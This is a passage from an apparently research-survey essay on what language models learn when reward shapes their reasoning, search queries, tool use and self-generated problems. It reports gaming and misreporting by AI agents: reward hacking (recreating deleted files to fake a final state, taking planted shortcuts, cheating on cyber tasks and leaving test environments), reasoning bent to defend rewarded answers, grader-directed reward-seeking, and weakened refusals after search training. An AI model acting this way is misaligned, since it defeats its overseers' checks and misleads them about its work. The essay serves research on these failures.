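Byrnes has since proposed an account of the human brain with a similar mixture of prediction and reward, which he presents as his own view rather than a consensus among neuroscientists. In his account, the cortex learns a model of the world by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. This limits what a person can think. For example, someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but can't think that they are seeing one.

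Within those limits, many thoughts are possible, and reward selects among them. When a thought such as "I'm going to eat sweets now" comes up, learned predictors estimate what it will lead to, such as a sweet taste. Mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these estimates with signals such as hunger and pain to produce an overall evaluation. A good evaluation strengthens the thought, which can then direct the muscles or bring up further thoughts, while a bad one discards it and the cortex produces another. Someone who thinks of going to the gym, and then of going to a café instead, is comparing two thoughts one after the other.

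Byrnes distinguishes learning to predict, which changes the connections in the brain, from being motivated to reduce prediction error, which would affect what a person chooses to do. He is confident that people learn to predict but doubts that they are motivated to reduce prediction error, since they seek out new things and don't spend their days in dark rooms, where prediction is easy. Reinforcement pre-training gives a model both, because the ordinary loss has already taught it to predict and the reward now also selects its thoughts for predicting well.

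In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger (2017) counts deliberately attending to an object or working out a sum as actions, even though they move no muscle and need not change what the senses receive. They qualify because they aim at a goal and can succeed or fail. The goal is usually *epistemic*, such as knowing the sum of 2 and 3, and reaching it changes the thinker instead of the world. Metzinger classes mind wandering as only mental behaviour because, although it may serve a purpose, the person hasn't consciously set a goal and can't deliberately stop.

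On this view, a model's chain of thought would be an action only if the model consciously represented its goal, and none of these experiments gives evidence about whether models do that. The ability to stop is easier to look for. The digit reader always takes a fixed number of glimpses. Tang and colleagues' models learn when to stop, but following a trained exit rule is very different from a person deciding to drop a train of thought.

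Metzinger's and Byrnes's accounts also differ over what makes a thought worth having. Metzinger suggests that the expected reward of most mental actions is ultimately the value of knowing something. In Byrnes's account, hunger and pain help determine which thoughts survive, so the selection of thoughts serves goals in the outside world from the start. Reinforcement pre-training resembles Metzinger's account, while a model whose thoughts earn reward for completing tasks or pleasing a judge is closer to Byrnes's.

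### Should rewarded thinking worry anyone?

One reason for concern is that reward can teach a network to plan without anyone building in a planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found plans for future moves in its internal activations, and when they altered a plan, the network's behaviour changed to match. The network also played better with extra time to compute before moving, an ability that appeared in training along with the plans. This is much stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues had for the maze-solving language model, where altering single layers had no effect.

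*Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes, however, that networks trained only to predict the next step, without reward, can also develop internal planning. A plan for finishing a puzzle or a sentence isn't a plan to affect anything else. So learned planning shows that the ability to plan can arise, but gives little information about what a system would use it for.

Training on rewards can also teach a model to justify rewarded answers at the expense of the truth. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a small language model for one kind of recommendation, such as accepting a delay to get a larger payoff, and then instructed it to favour the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the instructions less often, and its reasoning increasingly misread them or played them down to justify the recommendation it had learned. The same thing happened when the researchers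 swapped the two options, so the model was defending whichever one had been rewarded. Another language model graded the reasoning on a five-point scale, and its grades were within one point of a researcher's in 46 of the 50 cases checked.

Developers who want to save computation sometimes give a higher reward for a correct answer produced without thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) deals with a simpler trick that models trained this way can use, which is to label a response as non-thinking and then reason inside the answer. Hanna and Corrado's theory excludes a stranger possibility by assumption. An agent that expects an unavoidable penalty and discounts the future gains by thinking for as long as it can, because thinking delays the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, ten idle thoughts reduce the present value of a penalty of 1 to about 0.35.

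None of these rewards was for predicting text, so the results don't show that reinforcement pre-training distorts reasoning. But reinforcement pre-training does have a milder version of the problem, because it rewards a thought for helping to predict what an author wrote next, whether or not the author was right. On a page that argues for a false theory, thoughts that follow the theory's logic will be rewarded most.

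The argument against worrying is strongest for this kind of training because, as in ordinary training on stored text, no thought can change the word to be predicted. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method, a thought may run to thousands of tokens, but it gets credit for predicting only one word. Cohen and Hutter argued that, during training, the choices made by whatever directs a network's attention have only affected the calculation, and that premise still holds here. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning in one framework, as forms of fitting a model to data. That seems a fair description if the reward is the log-probability of stored text.

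It becomes less fair as the reward moves away from the text. A model can learn to exploit a judge's tastes, and a long horizon gives it more room to do so. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) rewards reasoning that correctly predicts the results of competing research ideas. The training compares each prediction with a known result, so it is as closed as the archive. But if a laboratory used the forecasts to decide which ideas to test, the forecasts would influence the results. If it then trained the model on those results, a line of reasoning could earn reward for its effect on the laboratory's choice. The computation also stops being closed once a chain of thought can include a search query, because the words the model picks then determine what it reads next.

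## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for searching and using tools?

A model writes a search query the same way it writes the rest of its chain of thought, but someone else wrote the text that comes back. What the model learns from searching depends on how its queries are scored. Early methods scored a query by whether the retrieved text helped the model predict words in stored text. Later methods reward a correct answer or a finished task, and reinforce every query that led up to it.

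### Retrieval in the service of prediction

In the simplest systems, a fixed retriever uses the user's question, unchanged, as the search query. It ranks documents by a hand-written formula, for example by how many of the question's rarer words they contain. Ordinary code then adds the top few documents to the model's input, and the model answers. Training may change how the model uses the documents, but it doesn't score the query or change which documents the model gets.

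Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained the retriever as well. Their model fills in words that the training code has blanked out of stored text, and it looks up documents before it guesses. The probability it gives to the right word *y* in a passage *x* is an average over the documents *z* it might retrieve:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) *p*(*z* | *x*)

Gradient descent then raises or lowers each document's relevance score in proportion to

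*r*(*z*) = [*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) − 1] × *p*(*z* | *x*),

which is positive when the document makes the right word more probable than an average retrieval does.

Suppose the passage mentions "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", and the missing word is "pyramidion". The retriever assigns a 10% probability to a document about pyramidions and 90% to a travel guide. The model gives the right word a probability of 80% with the pyramidion document and 5% with the guide, so the weighted average is 12.5%. The pyramidion document's *r* is (0.8/0.125 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.54, and the guide's is −0.54. The next update makes the retriever more likely to choose the pyramidion document.

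REINFORCE also compares each choice with an average, but it can score a choice only after making it. Here the training code can run the predictor on all the top-ranked documents. Training pushes the retriever only toward documents that help predict a word that is already fixed.

Even this signal allowed a shortcut if the searchable documents included the passage itself, because the retriever could find the original and the model could copy the missing word. Guu and colleagues point out that the retriever would then learn to look for exact matches and little else, so they excluded the original passage from the search.

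In *REPLUG*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) kept the language model frozen and trained only the retriever to find documents that improved the model's predictions. This improved GPT-3's language modelling by 6.3%.

### Keeping the tool calls that help

In these systems a retriever picks the documents. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had the language model write its own requests, to a search engine, a calculator, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. They showed the model a few examples and had it insert possible tool calls into stored text. They ran the calls, and kept a call only if

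*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*.

*L*⁺ is the model's loss on the words after the call when it is given both the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result, so a call can't pass just because its wording helps predict those words. *τ* is a threshold. Each loss is a weighted average over the next five tokens, with more weight on nearer tokens.

An example sentence in the paper says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose the loss just before "29%" is 1.9 with no call, 1.8 with a request to divide 400 by 1,400 but no answer, and 0.6 with the request and the calculator's answer of 0.29. The answer reduces the loss by 1.2, from 1.8 to 0.6, so the call is kept at a threshold of 1 but not at 2. Few calculator calls reduced the loss this much. Schick and colleagues had 3,680 examples with calculator calls at a threshold of 0.5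 and 138 at a threshold of 2.

The researchers then trained the model to predict the text with the surviving calls left in. It learned to make calls itself, and on a test of missing facts it used the question-answering tool 98.1% of the time. The rate was this high partly because the researchers let the model start a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. They also limited it to one call per input, in case it got stuck calling tools without writing anything.

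The filter selects calls for their consequences, but it measures those consequences over only five tokens of stored text. It also scores each call separately, so a call gets no credit for making a later call possible.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, dropped the stored text and rewarded the answer. The model thinks, writes a query between two markers, reads the three passages that come back, and repeats this until it answers or runs out of turns. Training maximises

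E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* × KL(π(*y* | *x*; *R*) ‖ π₀(*y* | *x*; *R*)).

Here *x* is a question, *R* is the search engine, and *y* is the whole episode, including the model's thoughts and queries, the retrieved passages and the answer. The reward *r* is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes drift from π₀, the model before this training. In these experiments *β* was only 0.001.

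In one example, the task is to name the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained with the same kind of reward but no search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the fragrance and found a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. After one more search, for McComb's location, it answered "McComb, Mississippi", which earns a reward of 1.

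Jin and colleagues tested two policy gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward. GRPO compares attempts at the same question with each other, as in the earlier example of a sum attempted eight times. If two of five attempts at this question are right, GRPO gives every token the model wrote in those two the same positive weight, 0.6 before rescaling.

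The query about McComb's location gets the same weight as the others, although the model already had the full answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the query as the model verifying its conclusion. They may be right, but the reward would be the same if the search were wasted.

The query about the fragrance found a passage that did not contain anyone's birthplace, but it made the next query possible. Toolformer's filter could not credit a query for that. A model trained over this longer horizon can learn to take steps whose only use is to prepare later steps.

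The update skips the retrieved passages, since the model didn't write them. This matters a good deal, as the average share of exact answers over seven sets of questions shows for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 18.1% |
| Fixed retrieval, using the question as the query | 30.4% |
| Answer reward without a search engine | 27.6% |
| Answer reward with a search engine | 43.1% |
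| The same, but also updating on retrieved passages | 34.3% |

The model searched more often as training went on. Nobody had told it when a search was worthwhile.

An exact-match reward can mark a correct answer wrong if it differs from the stored one. Asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's first album, the model found a passage describing a self-titled record "often referred to as" The Blue Album, and answered "Weezer". The stored answer is The Blue Album. Jin and colleagues list this as a failure of the model, but the album's title is *Weezer*, so it looks more like a failure of the scoring.

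### Right answers without the research

Rewarding a model only for its answer gives it no credit for how it found that answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, studied questions that describe something through a chain of clues, about ten on average. A careful agent would check every clue, but an agent rewarded only for correct answers tended to work from the last few and skip the others. Those last few clues are often enough to get the answer right.

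Their remedy has a second language model check which clues the agent identified, supported with a page it cited, and connected to its answer. A wrong answer still earns 0. A correct answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for evidence, measured against the best-supported attempt at the same question. The results for a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, were:

| Training | Correct, 64,000-token limit | Correct, 128,000-token limit | Pages cited |
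|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 20.5% | 3.8 |
| Then a reward for answers | 16.0% | 18.9% | 3.5 |
| Then a reward for answers and evidence | 17.9% | 24.8% | 4.3 |

(The last column covers only questions that all three agents got right.) The answer reward helped within the search limit used in training, but the model did worse than before when it was allowed to search more, because it had learned to stop early.

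The evidence reward also needed safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check that clues connect to the answer, agents found things that matched single clues but were unrelated to the question. The researchers also counted at most 20 cited pages, so that agents couldn't earn credit by citing everything.

An agent searching the open web may find the answer key. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent on public medical exam questions. On one older set, it retrieved pages that gave the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found such a page and no page with only the question, it answered 97.5% correctly, compared with 84.4% when the search results pointed to exam sites but the pages it opened gave nothing away. These leaks inflated overall scores by at most 4%. The agent was being tested, not trained, but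 a reward for correct answers would reinforce the same kind of search. Guu and colleagues could ban the original passage from a collection they controlled, which is much harder to do on the web.

Search agents are also meant to look things up, so graders need a rule for which lookups count as cheating. Under the grader instructions in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), an agent may use the network to learn how to solve a task, but not to fetch the solution. It may read a software library's documentation before writing a program, but it fails if it downloads the reference solution, even if it paraphrases what it found. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) cautions, however, that an agent can pass a test without meeting its requirements simply because the checking was weak.

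*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that the reward causes such shortcuts, because guessing and then checking the guess always beats giving up when the reward is for the answer. The paper says a controlled training experiment would be the natural test.

The evidence on invented references is also incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested openly available models at different stages of training on 900 questions. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented citations in models with further training, but not in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A simple scoring model that used only surface features scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations.

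That is what we would expect if training had rewarded answers for looking scholarly. But Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. Models that simply follow the instruction to cite something would produce much the same results. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right because nobody varied the reward.

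### When a tool can change what gets scored

Search-R1 queried a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its queries could not change that copy or the stored answers. An agent with a command line can change files, including those that a test checks. Its reward usually depends on the computer's final state, so it can earn the reward with any command that produces the right state, even if it hasn't done the work.

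In one example from *Tmax* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to use a command line, had to extract figures from financial documents but accidentally deleted the documents. It then made placeholder files with the same names and entered the figures by hand. It reasoned that the evaluation probably checked the final state, and wrote, "I'll manually create the final correct state." The test gave it no credit, so using that test as a reward would not have reinforced this workaround, but a test that checked only for the right files and figures might have.

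Agents often notice that they are taking a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents took them. In 59% of these runs, the agent used its notes to identify the shortcut or question whether the method was valid. In 43% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

More capable models do this too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026)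 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems.

These tests show what models do after many kinds of training, so they don't isolate the effect of training that rewards tool use. Isolating it would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

### What happens to refusals

Two studies make that comparison for search and examine what happens to a model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests. That training matters more for a search agent than for a chatbot. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that such agents assemble scattered information into clear steps with citations, and that tests which check only for a refusal don't measure how usable the result is.

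In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025, since revised) trained four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to search, following Search-R1 and using both PPO and GRPO. The models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the search training used only ordinary factual questions. The researchers then gave the models 1,170 harmful requests, and a language model scored the refusals, the answers and each search query for safety. Its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 100.

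In normal use, search training did not lower refusal scores. The Qwen models scored 91.8% for refusal before training and 92.5% after, and the Llama model scored 96.2% before and 97.1% after. When asked about money laundering, a Qwen model typically declined and searched for its legal consequences instead. The Llama model's queries were less reassuring, as it still sent harmful ones in 57% of cases when it searched the web.

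The results changed when a short prompt led the model to search before it could refuse. The original models, before search training, also did worse, but they tended to make a safe search and stop. The search-trained models often made several harmful queries, each about a different part of the request. Their search safety was up to 69.6% lower than the original models'. The safety of their answers also fell, by up to 31.8%, as they used the retrieved material in what they wrote.

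Yang and colleagues attribute this to the answer reward. A good query for a factual question usually stays close to the question, so training reinforces queries that mirror the request. Refusal training had instead taught the model to search for something else when a request was harmful. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while search safety under the trigger fell.

The training objective does little to prevent this. Its only link to the earlier training is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the training code computes that penalty on the training questions, none of which require a refusal. A model could therefore keep the penalty low and still change how it handles harmful requests.

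The researchers also averaged the models' internal activations at the start of harmful queries and of harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Pushing a model's activations away from the harmful end made its queries more cautious, so the direction affects behaviour. By step 200 of the search training, the models' queries under the trigger lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as before.

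Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward = answer reward − *λ* × max(0, **h** · **d**)

**d** is the harmful direction, which the researchers compute once before training. **h** is the activation at the start of the query, taken from a frozen copy of the original model. Both vectors have length 1. With *λ* at 16, if **h** has a component of 0.04 along **d**, the penalty is 0.64, well over half the reward for a correct answer.

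Ordinary questions were enough for this training because about one in ten of the queries the model wrote for them fell slightly on the harmful side, where the penalty could act. Search safety returned to its earlier level with little loss of accuracy, while a penalty on a random direction had no effect. When the researchers trained on harmful requests with the penalty and no answer reward, the model stopped searching or sent the single word "query". Both behaviors satisfied the penalty, but neither was useful.

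The repair is promising, but Yang and colleagues tested it against the same trigger that revealed the problem, so they don't know whether it would withstand an attack designed to circumvent it. They ran each training configuration only once, though the decline appeared in all of them.

### How much of the harm comes from the reward?

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, measured harmful final answers instead of queries, and used no trigger. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model help to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of search itself. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

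| System | Mixed requests | StrongREJECT requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
| Fixed retrieval | 44.3 | 51.0 | 87.3 |
| Search agent before reward training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
| After a reward for answers (PPO) | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| After SafeSearch (PPO) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Giving the model a search tool, before any reward, caused most of the increase on the first two sets. Fixed retrieval was the worst of all, although the model doesn't choose the query. It always gives the model documents about the harmful request, while an agent can respond without searching.

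With GRPO, the reward for answers lowered the harmful rates to 23.0%, 20.0% and 78.8%, so this reward doesn't always make a search agent more harmful in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that GRPO did more damage than PPO. The two studies measure different things, and Zhan and colleagues used extra terms to keep GRPO stable, which may have held the model closer to its original behaviour.

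SafeSearch mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests in training. On a harmful request, an unsafe answer loses 1.5 points and a safe one earns 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it is. A language model also scores each search query, adding 1 point if it is safe and subtracting 3.5 if it is not, but this score has a small weight in the reward. The training cut harmful answers by more than 90% on all three test sets, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. A 3-billion-parameter model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 49% of the disguised requests.

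Part of the improvement comes from searching less. On the mixed requests, the agent searched 22% of the time after SafeSearch training, compared with 73% after training with a reward for answers alone. Without the query scores, the harmful rate on these requests was 8.9% instead of 2.2%.

Zhan and colleagues also tried blocking the trained agent's unsafe queries without changing the agent itself. This lowered the harmful rate on the mixed requests only from 32.4% to 30.5%. A filter in the scaffold can stop a query, but the model may still write a harmful answer without that query.

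### A new goal or a weaker restraint?

The search-trained models in Yang and colleagues' study sent harmful queries one after another, but the evidence points more towards weakened restraint than towards a newly acquired harmful goal. Nothing in the training rewarded harm. The harmful direction was already present in the models before search training, which only moved their queries along it. Fixed retrieval also raised harmful answers more than reward training did, even though it has no search policy and so nothing that could have acquired a goal.

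But more than the models' restraint changed. Unlike the earlier models, which stopped, the search-trained models kept searching under the trigger until they found an answer, even when the researchers had started the response with a refusal. In that sense, they had probably become more goal-directed towards finding what was requested, which is the goal their developers were training them to pursue. Because the reward counted only the answers, training strengthened that pursuit and weakened the limits on it.

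More worryingly, a model might learn to pursue the reward itself. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI calls this *reward-seeking* and describes a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), which Naboulsi summarises, gives the clearest evidence that this can happen. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 environments they picked because the scoring was easy to exploit. The model learned to reason about how it was being graded and how to maximise its score, and it misbehaved in situations very different from its training. It still scored about as well as before on many of the researchers' standard alignment tests.

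That training was deliberately bad, and Qi and colleagues weren't studying search. The search experiments don't test for reward-seeking, and the skipped clues and mirrored queries both have simpler explanations. To test for it directly, researchers could change what the grader appears to reward, keep the question the same, and check whether the agent's searches change.

The answer affects which repairs developers can trust. If search training has only weakened a restraint, adding the missing consideration to the reward should largely restore it, as both remedies did. A model that pursued the reward itself might learn to be careful only where it expected someone to check. Anthropic writes in its assessment of its 2026 incidents that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward such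 behaviour.

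## What happens when a system chooses what it will predict?

A search agent chooses how to look for an answer, but somebody else writes the question and the answer key. Some systems choose what they predict as well, so they can also score well by choosing something easy to predict.

### A target that the network can move

Many image models learn without labels by predicting one view of a photograph from another. The training code crops or recolours the same photograph in two ways. An *encoder* network turns each version into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, *z*₁ for the first and *z*₂ for the second. A predictor *p* then tries to work out the second embedding from the first, and the loss is the squared distance between them:

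‖*p*(*z*₁) − *z*₂‖²

Predicting an embedding instead of pixels lets the network ignore details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. But the network also produces the target, *z*₂. This allows what researchers call *collapse*, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every photograph, the predictor outputs them too, and the loss is zero.

Collapse can happen without a reward or a policy. The target here depends on the network's own parameters, unlike the words of a stored text, so gradient descent can reduce the error by changing the target as well as the prediction.

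This family, known as joint-embedding methods, often prevents collapse with a *stop-gradient*, which makes the training code treat *z*₂ as fixed when it works out how to adjust the network. In an experiment in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), researchers removed only the stop-gradient. The loss quickly reached its lowest possible value, the outputs became constant, and the network's accuracy at recognising images fell to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among 1,000 categories.

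A version with single numbers shows why the stop-gradient helps. Suppose each view is one number with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and two views of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.9. The encoder multiplies its input by *w* and the predictor multiplies by *a*, so the average loss is

*w*²(*a*² − 1.8*a* + 1).

The best *a* is 0.9, which leaves a loss of 0.19*w*². Ordinary training can reduce this to zero by shrinking *w*. When training holds the target fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2*aw*(*a* − 0.9), which is zero when *a* is 0.9, so training no longer shrinks the embeddings. If the predictor copies its input, *a* is 1, the slope is 0.2*w*, and *w* shrinks again. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) reports that the full method also collapses when the predictor copies its input.

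The method in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) takes its targets from a second network whose parameters, *ξ*, slowly follow those of the first, *θ*:

*ξ* ← *τξ* + (1 − *τ*)*θ*

With *τ* at 0.99, the second network moves 1% of the way towards the first at each step, and gradient descent never adjusts it directly. *LeJEPA* (2025) replaces both devices with a term in the loss that pushes the embeddings to spread out evenly in all directions, so that a constant output scores badly. Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that this term doesn't achieve an even spread in practice and conflicts with the prediction part of the loss. Their looser version reached the same accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

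A low loss is poor evidence of learning when the network helps to set the target. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports small image experiments in which, without a stop-gradient, the loss became extremely low while the distances between embeddings shrank towards zero. The embeddings stayed apart when a stop-gradient was used, although the loss stayed higher.

### A model that writes its own exercises

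In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on problems it wrote itself. Each problem was built from a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model had to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input.

The same model alternates between proposing problems and solving them. Python runs each proposed program, and its output becomes the answer key. The training code rejects programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs when run twice. The solver then makes several attempts, and if *s* is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is

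*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

With eight attempts, the rewards are:

| Successful attempts | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward. Their formula gives the most to a problem that the solver gets right only once, but their description fits the proposer's expected reward better. If each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding, the expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸. This is highest, at 0.65, when *q* is about 26%, because harder problems too often go unsolved and receive no reward. Measuring difficulty more carefully, with 64 attempts, would lower the best *q* to about 6% and so push the proposer towards harder problems.

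One network plays both roles, but training scores each response only for the role that produced it. The network therefore gets no credit as a proposer for failing on purpose as a solver, and a deliberately wrong answer lowers its solver reward.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs.

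Training the proposer contributed little of this improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, another 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when they trained both. Most of the benefit seems to come from an endless supply of checkable problems, which a model can write without being rewarded for choosing them well.

### "To outsmart all these groups"

Zhao and colleagues recorded a disturbing chain of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment", at step 132 of training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It contained a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function, with the stated aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers saw several such cases in the Llama model and concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

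The trace is weak evidence of hostility towards people. The proposer's instructions were to write a program that takes deep reasoning to work out, and they described the exercise as an IQ test for a "test subject". The proposer also received reward when the solver failed. The trace restated this assignment in language that the model could have picked up from stories about villains. Developers should worry more that the assignment doesn't distinguish a difficult problem that teaches something from one that is merely convoluted.

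Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found another side effect, a decline in safety. They repeated the Absolute Zero training on two Qwen models for 200 steps and tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually fell. Published Absolute Zero models were also less safe than the models they started from. This resembles what search training did to refusals and may have the same cause. The study only compared models before and after training, so it can't show whether writing their own problems made them less safe or whether any reward training on code would have done so.

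### Hard problems that teach nothing

Longer training exposes the weakness in rewarding difficulty. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. For each theorem the model hadn't yet proved, a second model proposed a related, easier one for practice.

When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its theorems eventually became long and cluttered. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these practice theorems than before, but this didn't help it with the real ones.

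Bailey and colleagues added a *Guide*, a frozen copy of the starting model with a little extra training in formatting its scores. The Guide rates each practice theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward is multiplied by this rating. With the Guide, the clutter disappeared, and the projected share of theorems the solver would eventually prove rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that these projections vary by about a point. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems mattered more. With neither the unsolved theorems nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. The Guide also contains a good deal of human judgement, because the researchers wrote its instructions after reading practice theorems and noting their flaws.

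*CompassPlay* (2026) bases the proposer's reward on an estimate of how much a problem would teach the solver, instead of on difficulty. It compares the direction in which training on the new problem would move the solver's parameters with the direction for a set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. This approximates rewarding learning progress and takes little compute. In coding self-play, it beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics.

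The same reward failed in a theorem-proving experiment where the proposer could see its reference problem. By the 75th round, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies of the reference, many with only the names changed. A copy moves the parameters in exactly the right direction but adds nothing new to learn. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying rate to below 0.5%.

### Who decides what counts as an answer?

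Cluttered and copied problems waste training, but the solver still has to answer them correctly. A system can fail more seriously when it also influences which answers count as correct. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Survive or Collapse* with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote programs and predicted their outputs.

They varied two things. A *gate* either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or admitted everything the training code could read. The solver's reward either came from Python or measured agreement among 16 attempts at the same problem. For example, an answer that 12 of the attempts share earns 12/16, or 0.75, whether it is right or wrong. The proposer's reward was for difficulty, measured against either Python's output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. The model began with an accuracy of about 14% and ended with:

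| Answer key for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's output | Python's output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Python's output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Proposer's own claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Proposer's own claim | Python's output | Not tested | 0.6% |

Without the gate, the solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. If all 16 attempts answer "0", each receives the full reward, which is the text equivalent of the constant embedding. Within about 200 steps, agreement was almost perfect and accuracy was almost zero.

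The solvers that Python graded failed for a different reason. Their proposers filled the training data with programs that have no stable output, such as ones whose output depends on a random ordering. An independent grader can't help much if the system can choose questions that have no definite answer. When Pu and colleagues switched to a tiny language in which every accepted expression has exactly one answer, the independently graded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate, but the solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse.

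Agreement worked even with the gate on, which is surprising because the gate never gives the solver the right answer. This is probably because a model with some skill at reading code will agree on the correct output more often than on any particular wrong one, as long as a correct output exists. But answering "0" every time would still earn full marks, so the incentive to do so remains, even though the solver didn't do this in these runs.

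The effects of a leaky gate were easy to miss. When it admitted 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed. At 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%, but the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so developers who watched only that average would not have noticed the failure.

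Letting a system choose its own questions therefore seems fairly harmless if something outside its influence determines which questions have answers and what those answers are, and if developers measure progress on problems the system didn't write. Absolute Zero meets both conditions. Its proposer can fill the training with useless puzzles, but the model's test scores will then stop improving, and someone can notice. A system that also decides which answers are good can set its own standard of success.

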